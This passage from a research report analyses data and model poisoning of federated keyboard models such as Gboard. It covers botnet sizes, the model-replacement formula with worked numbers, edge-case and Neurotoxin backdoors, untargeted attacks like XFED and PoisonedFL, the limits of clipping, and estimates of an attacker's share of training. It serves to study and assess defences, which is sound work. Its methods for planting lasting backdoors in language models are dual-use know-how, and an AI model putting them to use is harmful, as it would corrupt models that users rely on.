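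An attacker who wanted to run his own training software on hijacked devices would need to build a botnet or get administrative access to one. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found in its *Preliminary Injunction Order* that the operators of one Android botnet, BADBOX 2.0, controlled more than ten million infected devices. They used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to other criminals. The court's figure is not an independent count, because Google, which brought the case against unnamed defendants, supplied the evidence. The court warned that the operators could at any moment turn the network to new crimes, such as ransomware and attacks that overload websites.

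In autumn 2026, Google and its partners shut down the servers behind another botnet, XCPE. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* accuses the manufacturer, Videostrong, of building a backdoor into its set-top boxes and selling access to criminals. This kind of backdoor is a hidden way into a device and is unrelated to a model's predictions. It let the botnet's operators install apps without the owner's knowledge and run commands with system-level privileges. Google also took down servers belonging to Videostrong's customers, and expected this to cut off at least ten million more hijacked devices.

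Later that year HUMAN disrupted BADBOX 3.0, which produced about 40 billion bid requests a day at its peak, according to Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026). HUMAN did not give the total number of devices.

| Botnet | Reported | Devices | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX | 2023 | More than 74,000 | HUMAN |
| BADBOX 2.0 | 2025 | More than 10 million | Google, accepted by a US court |
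| Kimwolf | January 2026 | More than 2 million | The security company Synthient |
| XCPE | Autumn 2026 | More than 1.3 million | Google |

These counts are uncertain. The security company Trend AI found about 1.47 million devices infected with XCPE and thought the true number was higher, according to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026). For Kimwolf, Synthient saw about 12 million different internet addresses a week, six times its estimate of the number of infected devices, so counting addresses can greatly overstate a botnet's size.

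Given the botnet sizes in the table, some attack papers are more realistic than Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest, though others are as unrealistic as they say. They point out that researchers often assume the attacker controls 25% of all clients, which for Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean 250 million devices. No botnet in the table is nearly that large. But ten million devices would be 1% of installations, a hundred times the 0.01% that they consider practical for model poisoning. They based that limit on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not on a count of hijacked phones. If the limit holds, it is because most hijacked devices are the wrong kind or cannot get into training.

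### Hijacked devices and training clients

A device in a botnet can take part in training only if it runs the right app in the right language, passes device attestation, meets the other conditions for training, and is then chosen by the server. Set-top boxes, for example, meet the condition of being plugged in, but people rarely write messages on them.

A server that accepted only certified phones would reject the devices in most of these botnets. According to the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025), BADBOX 2.0 infected products such as TV streaming boxes, digital projectors, picture frames and car entertainment systems. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) states that all ten million devices were uncertified and ran the open-source version of Android without Google's security protections. Infosecurity Magazine's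 *Badbox Returns to Spread Ad Fraud and Proxyjacking Payloads* reports that HUMAN describes the devices in BADBOX 3.0 the same way.

XCPE shows the risk of relying on certification alone. Google allowed Videostrong to make devices with Google's apps preinstalled, which requires compatibility and security tests. Videostrong's boxes evaded those tests by loading the malicious code only after a device had first started up. According to invidis, Plume, one of Google's partners in the operation, found the backdoor on certified devices. Google has since changed its review process. A phone maker that did the same as Videostrong could hijack certified phones that people type on every day.

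The SlopAds apps came from Google Play, so many were probably on ordinary certified phones that could take part in training. But Android isolates apps from each other, so a downloaded app normally cannot change Gboard's training examples or model updates. The attacker would also need an unpatched security hole to get around this isolation. Shejwalkar and colleagues list compromising a popular app, or a software component that many apps share, as one way to build a botnet.

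Shejwalkar and colleagues think ordinary data poisoning could involve more phones, up to about 0.1%, because the attacker does not have to break into the training software. Volunteers in a campaign like the one against CNN could install Gboard on their own phones and type the same phrase every day. Their phones would pass device attestation because they are genuine.

An employee might be able to do more damage than a botnet. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it more plausible that an insider, rather than a botnet, would control a tenth or more of all clients. They add that an insider could probably also control the training server, and would then not need false clients.

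### What practitioners fear

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations that use machine learning, and more named poisoning than any other attack as the one that would affect them most. One financial company cited Tay as an example of what it feared. But the interviews covered machine learning in general, mostly systems trained on companies' own servers, and they measured concern, not how often attacks happen. They provide little evidence about phone products with millions of clients.

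### Why attacks on federated products might stay unknown

None of the real attacks described above was on a federated product. If nobody has publicly reported one, that is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because Google keeps no log of phones' individual updates in which to look for an attack. In the earlier cases, Google could see the false reports to Gmail, and anyone could read Tay's posts.

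A failed attack could look like an ordinary fault, such as the bugs in Google's first models for Smart Text Selection. If poisoning spoiled a training run, engineers might change some settings and start again without suspecting an attacker. A successful backdoor could be just as hard to recognise, because users might blame a strange suggestion on the keyboard's usual mistakes. A company that did find an attack would have little commercial reason to announce it.

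The software on captured botnets is better evidence of what criminals find worthwhile. The add-on programs that Google and HUMAN describe on XCPE and BADBOX 3.0 fake advertising views, sell the owner's internet connection and install more malware. These can all earn money as soon as a device is infected, whereas poisoning a keyboard model would earn nothing until a company had finished training and released it.

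## How a participant can corrupt the shared model

Data poisoning gives an attacker limited power, because the phone's training program still sets how many times to go through the false examples and how large a step to take (the learning rate). In model poisoning, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied it, the attacker controls both. He can also change any number in the finished update and switch tactics from one round to the next.

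In a baseline test, the attacker used only false training examples. Averaging cancelled most of his contribution, and honest updates in later rounds soon removed the rest. The server had to select him often, and even then the model changed slowly. By controlling the update itself, he could overcome the averaging in a single round.

### Model replacement

In the method that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement, the attacker prepares a complete model with a backdoor and tries to make the server adopt it. They write one round of training as:

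w(t+1) = w(t) + (η/n) Σ Δ_k

n is the number of clients in the whole population, not the number of examples, and the sum covers the clients in the cohort. The server's learning rate, η, sets how far the model moves in each round. If η equals n divided by the cohort size, the server adds the plain average of the cohort's updates to the model.

Suppose the attacker wants the next model to be X. He sets w(t+1) equal to X and solves for his own update:

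Δ_attacker = (n/η) × (X − w(t)) − (sum of the honest updates)

The attacker cannot see the honest updates. But when training is nearly finished, they mostly reflect individual users' habits, so they point in different directions and roughly cancel out. He can then ignore them, take the difference between his model and the current shared model, and multiply it by n/η.

In an example with ten clients who all join every round, η = 1 and a single parameter is at 2.00. The attacker wants to move the parameter to 3.00, a change of +1.00, so he multiplies that change by 10.

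| Stage of training | Sum of nine honest updates | Attacker's update | New parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished | +0.01 | +1.00 (not multiplied) | 2.10 |
| Nearly finished | +0.01 | +10.00 | 3.00 |
| Early | −4.50 | +10.00 | 2.55 |

The derivation assumes that the honest updates nearly cancel, which is not true in the last row. It also assumes that the server accepts updates of any size and that the attacker knows n/η. In the experiments, a multiplier smaller than n/η still planted the backdoor, and a larger one did not ruin the model, so a rough estimate of n/η would be enough. A limit on update size is a much bigger obstacle for the attacker. If the server cut every update to at most 0.50, the attacker's +10.00 would move the parameter only to about 2.05.

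### The experiments on images and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, and on Reddit posts. In the image task, they wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. In the Reddit task, they wanted it to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

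| | CIFAR-10 images | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 100 |
| Model parameters | 2.7 million | 10 million |
| Multiplier n/η | 100 | About 100 |
| Backdoor accuracy just after one malicious update | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Effect on main-task accuracy | None | None |

Backdoor accuracy is the share of trigger inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. A single false-data update had no such effect in either task. The team also planted ten sentences at once in the Reddit model. The model then completed each one as the attacker wanted at least 90% of the time, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

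The backdoors faded at very different speeds after the attacker left. One of the weakest, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. "Like driving" is a common phrase, so honest clients' data probably corrected it. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds, when the model was still learning common words from honest clients, faded quickly, while those planted near the end of training tended to last.

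They also measured average backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds when the attacker controlled a fixed share of clients and the server chose participants at random. In the image task, an attacker controlling 1% of clients achieved the same accuracy as a data-poisoning attacker controlling 20%. In the Reddit task, controlling 0.01% of clients, or about eight, gave an average accuracy of 50%. The server would select one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds on average, so the 50% probably combines periods when the backdoor worked with periods when it didn't.

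To match model replacement on the Reddit data, data poisoning needed 400 of 80,000 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5%, or about 2,000, according to its results section. Model replacement therefore needed 50 to 250 times fewer clients.

The image results are weaker evidence than the Reddit ones. Only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature, so no honest client could correct the model directly. The team also measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out pictures per backdoor.

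Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that people use the model while it trains, so even a short-lived backdoor could do harm. On Gboard, a backdoor that lasts 20 rounds would reach users only if the attacker planted it shortly before the checkpoint chosen for release.

### Whether clipping and weak noise are enough

Clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit, counters an attack that relies on multiplying an update by 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested it together with random noise, using 1,000 clients per round. The attack still worked for some sentences when 50 of the clients were malicious. With a clipping limit of 15, however, the backdoored models for five of the ten sentences were farther from the shared model than the limit allowed. The researchers concluded that settings strict enough to stop the attack would also make the model much worse at its main task.

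Sun, Kairouz and colleagues disputed this in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). Three of the four authors worked at Google, including McMahan, who had helped invent federated averaging. The team used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 3,383 writers as clients and 30 taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the team let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits.

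The attacker knew the clipping limit and kept updates within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself but worked once the server also added a little noise, far less than a privacy guarantee would need.

Even without these defences, the attack became weaker when the attacker controlled less than 1% of clients. Targeting more writers also made the attack harder, because the model had to learn more exceptions and honest clients had more correct examples to counteract them. Sun and colleagues limited their claim to known attacks and expected that someone might design better ones.

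*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a repeat of this experiment. Without a defence, backdoor accuracy on EMNIST reached about 88% after 300 rounds. With a clipping limit of 5 and weak noise, it fell to 16%, with little effect on the main task. Clipping alone did much less on Reddit comments, where backdoor accuracy was still between 60% and 70% on the three tasks tested with a limit of 10. The right limit depends on the model and the data, so a limit that works for digits is a poor guide to the right one for a keyboard model.

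### Rare inputs

Sun and colleagues had targeted digits that honest clients could correct. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) targeted inputs that honest clients would seldom or never have. They called this attack an edge-case backdoor and tested it on five tasks.

| Data | Clients | Rare input | Planted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
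| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Tweets | 1,948 | Praise for the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative opinion |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

In the simplest version, called data poisoning, the attacker mixed false examples with ordinary ones and left the training program alone. Clipping slowed this attack but did not stop it, because the attacker could add part of the backdoor in each of many rounds. Wang and colleagues found that data poisoning could work if the inputs were rare and the mixture was right, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier found it ineffective. It is the only version that an attacker could try against Gboard's newest system, where phones compute no updates.

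In the stronger versions, the attacker controlled the training program and kept his model within a set distance of the shared one. With carefully chosen distances, these attacks got past every defence in the main comparison, including clipping and several alternatives to plain averaging. The attacker took part in one round out of ten. In another test, adding enough noise stopped a backdoor but lowered the model's accuracy, especially on unusual images.

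The difference between Wang's results and Sun's depends largely on how many of the rare examples honest clients hold with correct labels. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of those examples. The attack was weaker but still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them, and weaker again when they held 90%.

Some of the test conditions also favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues say they can plant these backdoors if 0.5% to 1% of clients are malicious, which is a large share for a phone product. For the Reddit task, the main text gives 100 clients per round but the appendix gives 10, so one attacker would be either 1% or 10% of the clients in a round.

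Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, any model with adversarial examples has a nearby version with a backdoor. The proof requires a layer with at least as many outputs as there are examples, and a small keyboard model trained on hundreds of millions of sentences has no layer close to that size. They further proved that checking an arbitrary network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method can check every network in a reasonable time. This result concerns the worst case, and engineers might still find a particular backdoor by trying the right sentence.

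### Why rarity helps the attacker and limits the harm

A backdoor with a rare trigger lasts longer because few honest participants have examples that would correct it. It also needs a smaller update, which fits more easily under a clipping limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this by changing one word at a time in their sentence about pasta.

| End of the sentence | Change | Length of the malicious update |
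|---|---|---|
| "is delicious" | Original | 53.3 |
| "tastes delicious" | Rarer trigger word | 26.7 |
| "is amazing" | More common planted word | 37.3 |
| "is palatable" | Rarer planted word | 89.5 |

A rarer trigger phrase halved the length of the attack needed, but a rarer planted word increased it by two-thirds. The easiest backdoor to plant therefore suggests a common word after an unusual phrase. An advertiser would usually want the opposite, an unusual brand name after a common phrase.

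Wang and colleagues acknowledged that edge-case backdoors are unlikely to come up often or affect many users. They were more concerned that small groups, such as people of a particular ethnicity or with uncommon handwriting, might suffer most of the errors.

Large cohorts make the trade-off worse for the attacker. Gboard's first federated next-word model learned from about 400 sentences per phone. At five words a sentence, a cohort of 6,500 phones would supply 13 million words per round. A trigger that made up one word in a million would then appear about 13 times in each round's honest data. To appear only once per round on average, it would have to be 13 times rarer, and someone who typed 500 words a day would type it about once in 70 years. At that rate, the 14.37 million users in the US Spanish test would together type it about 550 times a day. That could matter if the attacker's aim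 were to insult a small group, but it would be worth very little as advertising.

### Making a backdoor last

Backdoors fade because honest clients keep changing the parameters that hold them. For example, if an attacker raises a parameter to plant a backdoor and honest training later lowers it, the backdoor disappears. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, tried to prevent this by choosing parameters that honest clients are less likely to change, instead of choosing rare inputs.

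In each round, most of the change from honest clients is in a small number of parameters. The Neurotoxin attack avoids those parameters and puts the backdoor into others that honest clients seldom change much. The attacker guesses which parameters to avoid from how the model changed in the previous round. That would be harder in Gboard's older system, where a phone had to wait at least 48 hours before taking part again, so no single phone would see two successive checkpoints.

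Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker left before the backdoor's accuracy fell below 50%. They clipped updates in every experiment, using the tightest limit that did not harm normal training. The table gives results for next-word prediction on Reddit posts, where the planted completions were insults about groups of people.

| Condition | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
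|---|---|---|
| The paper's lead example | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Three-word trigger | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| One-word trigger | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 56 rounds | 154 rounds |

The rows differ in the number of rounds the attacker joined and in other settings, so figures can be compared only within a row. The one-word result is the most worrying because the trigger was a common word for a skin colour. The model suggested "people", then "are", then the insult, so a user who kept accepting suggestions would get the whole sentence. This result weakens the rule that only rare triggers last, although a common trigger would also be easier for testers and users to notice.

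In one test, weak noise shortened the life of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary attack's backdoor from 17 to 13. Noise changes every parameter, including those Neurotoxin relies on because honest participants' updates change them little. Zhang, Panda and colleagues accept that their attack may fail where heavier noise prevents the ordinary attack from planting a backdoor.

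The paper describes its attackers as supplying between about 0.2% and 1% of all updates in its main experiments. This is correct over a whole training run, but the attacker joined at least 40 rounds and held one place in ten in each. In the larger test, the attacker joined 150 rounds and held one place in 100 in each. A single phone in a Gboard cohort of 6,500 would hold about 0.015% of the places. The backdoors' lifespans are also short compared with Gboard's training runs, which lasted from 530 to 3,600 rounds for the languages described earlier. Even with the longest lifespan, 154 rounds, the attacker would have to finish planting the backdoor fairly close to the chosen checkpoint.

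### Untargeted attacks

An attacker who wants to make the model worse for everyone has to counteract the updates from all the honest clients. Suppose nine clients each send an update of +0.10 and a tenth sends −0.90. The average is zero, so the model learns nothing from that round. Clipping would rule out such a large update. If two attackers among ten send −0.10 each, the average falls only from +0.10 to +0.06, and the model still improves, but more slowly. A backdoor is easier to plant with few clients because most honest updates do not concern the trigger.

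Sun and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks are also easier to detect, because they lower the accuracy that engineers already measure. An untargeted attack on Gboard would be more likely to spoil a training run than to reach users.

Researchers have devised many ways to make these attacks less obvious. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a common test system for 15 attacks and 17 defences in their survey and benchmark, *SoK*, because earlier researchers had often tested a defence against only a few attacks and under inconsistent conditions. They class most attacks that falsify updates as untargeted. They place model replacement, edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin in a hybrid category because these attacks combine false examples with changes to the training itself.

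| Attack | What the attacker sends | What he needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian random | Random numbers | Nothing about other clients |
| Sign flipping | His own honest update, reversed | Nothing about other clients |
| A Little Is Enough | A typical honest update, shifted slightly | The average and spread of honest updates |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest client's update | That client's update |
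| Min-Max | A harmful update no further from the honest ones than they are from each other | The honest updates |

Random and sign-flipping attacks date from the early years of this research. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that defences based on robust statistics, such as taking the median of the updates, can block them. Attacks that stay close to the honest updates are harder to filter out, because honest updates also vary, and a small shift by many clients can still do damage.

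In the Mimic attack, a malicious participant sends the server a copy of an honest user's update. This gives that user's data too much influence on the shared model and everyone else's too little, and the server cannot distinguish the copy from a real update.

An attacker cannot read other people's updates, but he could estimate their average and spread by computing honest updates on the phones he controls. He would then have to combine the results from those phones and coordinate what they send.

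### Consistency and coordination

PoisonedFL, a recent attack, uses fake clients that push the model's parameters in a consistent direction across rounds, so that small changes add up rather than cancel out. The fake clients have to pass any checks the server makes on participants.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack by hijacked phones that never communicate with each other. They need no coordination because they all run the same malware. Communicating would require a network that the attacker has to maintain and that a firewall might detect. The malware on each phone computes an honest update and then pushes it in a harmful direction. It bases the size of the push on how much the shared model has changed between rounds, since updates of about that size are unlikely to stand out.

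Mouri and colleagues measured damage as the drop in accuracy, averaged over the last tenth of training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. For PoisonedFL, the 20% were fake clients.

| How the server combined updates | Loss from XFED, in percentage points | Loss from PoisonedFL, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.5 | 62.4 |
| Median | 26.1 | 38.2 |
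| Average without the extreme values | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| FLTrust, which checks updates against trusted data | 8.8 | 6.1 |

With a plain average, XFED reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. PoisonedFL did more damage than XFED against the median here and about the same against the average without extremes, but XFED did far more against most of the other defences. Mouri and colleagues nevertheless state that their attack, XFED, beat the others by a wide margin in almost all cases. FLTrust kept the accuracy lost to XFED below 9 percentage points on every data set, but it requires the server to keep a small set of trusted examples.

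XFED removes the need for communication, but it still requires many devices. Mouri and colleagues note that 20% of a million clients would be 200,000 phones. Most of their tests simulated 100 clients or fewer, though they reported similar results for a population of 50,000 with 500 clients per round, again with 20% malicious. Their data covered images, shopping records and physical activity, but no text.

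They nevertheless offer Gboard as a hypothetical target. Malware would wait for the keyboard to start training, then alter the update before the phone sends it. In Google's newest system, the malware would have no update to alter and would have to falsify training examples instead.

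## Whether corruption works at the scale of a real product

Many of the attacks described so far gave the attacker at least 1% of the clients or a guaranteed place in the cohort. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks with far smaller shares of the clients and concluded that federated learning on phones is "highly robust in practice", even with defences that take little computation.

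Two of the four authors, Kairouz and Ramage, worked at Google. Google's engineers know better than outsiders how these systems run, but they also had an interest in showing that the systems were safe. The team took its limits on the attacker's share from a discussion among experts at a Google workshop and from two earlier papers that Kairouz or Ramage had co-written. It experimented on public data because companies do not release the data their products train on.

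### The two attackers they consider realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by their goals, knowledge and abilities. They settle on untargeted attacks, then distinguish attackers by whether they can rewrite a phone's update or only its training examples, whether they can see the current model, and whether they can adapt the attack during training or must prepare it beforehand.

The answers give eight combinations, and the team rejected six. Two are contradictory, because anyone who can rewrite updates can also see the model. In three others, the attacker has broken into phones and can see the model, but doesn't use the strongest attack this allows. In the sixth, he keeps adapting his false examples without seeing the model, so he has nothing to adapt them to. Two attackers remain:

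| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What he controls | Training examples on the phone | The update itself |
| Does he see the current model? | No | Yes, when the server picks one of his phones |
| When he acts | Once, before training | Throughout training |
| Largest realistic share of clients | 0.1% | 0.01% |

By one count, earlier papers on untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, with the attacker controlling 20% to 50% of them.

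The paper's model of a data-poisoning attacker fits Gboard's newest system well, although the paper is five years older. In that system, a phone uploads its examples once, and its owner never sees the model during training.

The limits in the table also assume that the company keeps fake devices out. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its device attestation before it uses federated learning. Their conclusion therefore doesn't apply to a product whose attestation has failed.

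### How much accuracy the attacks cost

The team used three data sets. One, FEMNIST, contains letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, and the team split each person's images into ten parts to simulate a larger population. Another, Purchase, contains shopping records that the model must sort into 100 classes.

| Data | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
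| CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

For data poisoning, the attacker gave his examples false labels. One method reversed the list of categories, so that in a ten-category task the first became the tenth and the second the ninth. Another used the label to which a stand-in model gave the lowest probability. For model poisoning, the attacker ran gradient descent backwards to increase the model's errors, then made the update as large as the server would accept.

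The server combined updates in one of four ways: a plain average, an average of clipped updates, Multi-Krum, or the trimmed mean. The last two discard outliers. Multi-Krum averages only the updates closest to their neighbours, and the trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging.

With a plain average and the largest realistic shares of attackers, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

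| Data | No attack | Data poisoning (0.1% of clients) | Model poisoning (0.01% of clients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for FEMNIST. The introduction puts the loss from model poisoning at about 10 percentage points and the loss from data poisoning at about 2, while the results section puts them at about 2 and 5. The models still learned in every case, which disproved earlier claims that one malicious client would stop a plain average from working. But if the introduction's figures are right, "highly robust" is too strong, because a loss of 9 or 10 points is larger than the 3 to 7 points that the same authors say could give a competitor an advantage.

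The other three rules did much better. When the attacker controlled a realistic share of clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any data set, and even at 1% of clients, most attacks lowered it by less than 1 point. At realistic shares, clipping protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, so Shejwalkar and colleagues questioned whether more elaborate rules are needed.

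The team also tested whether an attacker could succeed slowly. When 0.1% of clients poisoned the model over 5,000 rounds, models protected by Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while those protected by clipping lost just under 5 points. This is the most relevant test for Gboard, which relies on clipping and trains for thousands of rounds. It suggests that clipping limits slow poisoning but does not stop it, although the attacker controlled ten times the share of clients that the team considers realistic.

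The data-poisoning figures probably overstate the damage. In the main tests, each malicious FEMNIST client trained on 20,000 false examples, while an honest client had about 20. With malicious clients limited to 100 times as many examples as the average honest client, the damage was negligible.

### Why a plain average survived

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the result for plain averaging to how the server chooses clients. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it picks a malicious one about once in 200 rounds. In a 500-round FEMNIST run, that would happen two or three times.

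When it does happen, the damage is total. A plain average doesn't limit the size of an update, so the attacker can multiply his update by an enormous number (the team suggests 1 followed by 20 zeros), and the model learns nothing from then on. But the team scored each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model that trained well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would score nearly as well as one that nobody attacked. This measure is fair for a company that can go back to its best checkpoint, but it doesn't show that a plain average can withstand an attack.

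The explanation also depends on small cohorts. In a Gboard cohort of 6,500, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of clients would have an average of 0.65 phones in each round, and about half of all rounds would include at least one. The attacker could ruin an unprotected model within the first few rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger cohorts make this attack on a plain average more damaging, but their main experiments used only 25 to 50 clients per round.

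Gboard is therefore safe from this attack only if every update is clipped. The newest system ensures this because the servers do the clipping, but the older one relied on phones to clip their own updates. The good results for clipping assume that attackers' updates are clipped too, so they fit the newest system better than the one Google was using when the paper came out.

The simulated populations were also too small to test such small shares. The CIFAR-10 simulation had 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of that is a tenth of a client. The result for that share cannot represent a fixed group of hijacked phones, which is what a real attacker would have.

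### Backdoors at the same scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, which need fewer clients than untargeted attacks. In the Reddit experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of clients achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50%, though the server did not clip updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% the realistic limit for model poisoning.

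In an appendix to *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can plant a backdoor with simple false labels even against the best defences, although the same technique has no effect as an untargeted attack on an undefended system. Their finding that production systems are robust applies to untargeted attacks, so it does not show that a keyboard is safe from a planted suggestion.

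The rare-input backdoors that Wang and colleagues tested are less worrying for a large product because they required 0.5% to 1% of clients to be malicious, which would mean 33 to 65 phones in every Gboard cohort.

### Later challenges

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, concluded that federated systems are "considerably less robust than previously thought". They found that the effects of earlier untargeted attacks partly cancel out across training rounds. One such attack reversed the direction of its changes to more than 35% of the parameters from each round to the next. Their attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this by using the same randomly chosen direction every round, and makes its updates smaller if a defence seems to be filtering them out. It got past eight defences without access to honest clients' data or updates.

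This is a reasonable criticism of Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose strongest attack computes a new direction each time the server picks a malicious client. Small pushes that add up over thousands of rounds could do more damage than their tests suggest. But the experiment that Xie and colleagues use to motivate their attack has one fake client for every five genuine ones. For an English keyboard model trained on 11.8 million phones, that ratio would mean about 2.4 million fake phones.

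Xie and colleagues agree that hijacking a large share of genuine phones is too expensive. They propose running fake ones in Android emulators on a laptop, and give Google's next-word prediction as an example target. The fake phones would first have to pass device attestation. The two papers differ mainly on whether a company can keep fake phones out, and less on how averaging works.

In a broader comparison, the 2025 benchmark *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues tested every pairing of their attacks and defences on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives their mean results for plain averaging and for clipping.

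| Measure | Plain average | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under model-poisoning attacks, MNIST | 62.4% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy under model-poisoning attacks, CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| Success of targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, MNIST | 76.7% | 75.6% |

The model-poisoning attacks in the first two rows were untargeted. Clipping recovered part of the accuracy lost to these attacks, but it hardly reduced the success of backdoors. A tighter clipping limit might have worked better, as it did for Sun and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no robust defence against either kind of attack when clients held different kinds of data. This matters for keyboards because people type very different things.

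The benchmark doesn't overturn the results for large products, because all its simulated clients took part in every round and the attacker never had to wait for the server to pick him. It supports the claim that clipping is a weak general defence against backdoors more strongly than the claim that anyone could plant one in Gboard.

### An attacker with 10,000 phones

Daly and colleagues published enough detail about an English Gboard model to estimate how much of its training an attacker could supply. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from those figures and do not come from Google.

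Suppose an attacker has 10,000 phones that the server accepts as genuine. The cohort is 6,500 and training lasts 5,000 rounds, so there are 32.5 million places to fill. The attacker's average number of places per round is:

malicious clients per round = phones × turns per phone / rounds

In the older system, a phone could take part in this run up to eight times:

10,000 × 8 / 5,000 = 16 per round, or 0.25% of the cohort

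In the newest system, the servers had 11.8 million uploads. If they use each equally often, an upload gets 32.5 / 11.8 = 2.75 turns:

10,000 × 2.75 / 5,000 = 5.5 per round, or 0.085% of the cohort

The attacker's share falls by about two-thirds. The figure of 16 is a maximum, reached only if the server picks each of his phones almost as soon as its six-day waiting period ends. The figure of 5.5, which assumes that each phone can contribute only one upload, is closer to what would happen because the new system spreads the turns evenly.

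The difference arises because the older system tended to favour phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. An attacker can leave his phones plugged in and connected to wi-fi all day, so they are ready whenever the server needs clients. In the new system, keeping a phone available after it has uploaded its examples gives him no advantage.

The older system also reached fewer honest phones, so the attacker's share of contributors would have been larger even without extra turns. If all 10,000 of the attacker's phones had contributed to the Japanese model, they would have made up 0.12% of contributors under the older system and 0.056% under the new one.

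The older system also gave an attacker more control over timing. The English model took 85 days to complete 8,616 rounds, or about 14 minutes per round. An attacker could have kept his phones offline until late in training and then connected them all at a quiet hour. If the server had picked all 10,000 phones over the next 20 rounds, they would have filled 500 places per round, nearly 8% of the cohort, for almost five hours. This is an extreme case, but backdoors planted late in training tend to last longest. In the new system, the training program decides when to use each upload, so the attacker cannot choose the rounds.

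For this English model, 10,000 phones would be more than eight times the realistic limit for model poisoning (1,180 phones), but within the limit for data poisoning (11,800), which is the relevant one for the new system. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues' results, an untargeted attack of this size would do negligible harm. Whether a backdoor would work is less certain, because none of the experiments described above used five or six malicious clients in a cohort of thousands.

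### Smaller languages

If a language has a tenth as many users and the new system collects 1.18 million uploads, the same 10,000 phones supply 0.85% of the uploads and fill about 55 places in every cohort of 6,500. That share is within the 0.5% to 1% range in which Wang and colleagues planted backdoors with rare triggers, and more than eight times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning.

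The calculation for the older system needs an adjustment, because 1.18 million phones with eight turns each could fill only about 1,450 rounds, not 5,000, even if every phone used all its turns. The attacker would then also hold about 55 places per round. In a shorter run, the attacker's phones could still use all eight turns while most honest phones would use only some of theirs, so the attacker's share would be larger.

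Xu and colleagues published estimated populations and maximum turns for several Gboard models from the older system. The table shows the same calculation for four of them, again with 10,000 malicious phones and a cohort of 6,500.

| Language | Estimated phones | Rounds | Maximum turns | Malicious clients per round if all phones take equal turns | Malicious clients per round at maximum turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
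| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 3.9 (0.06%) | 8.3 (0.13%) |
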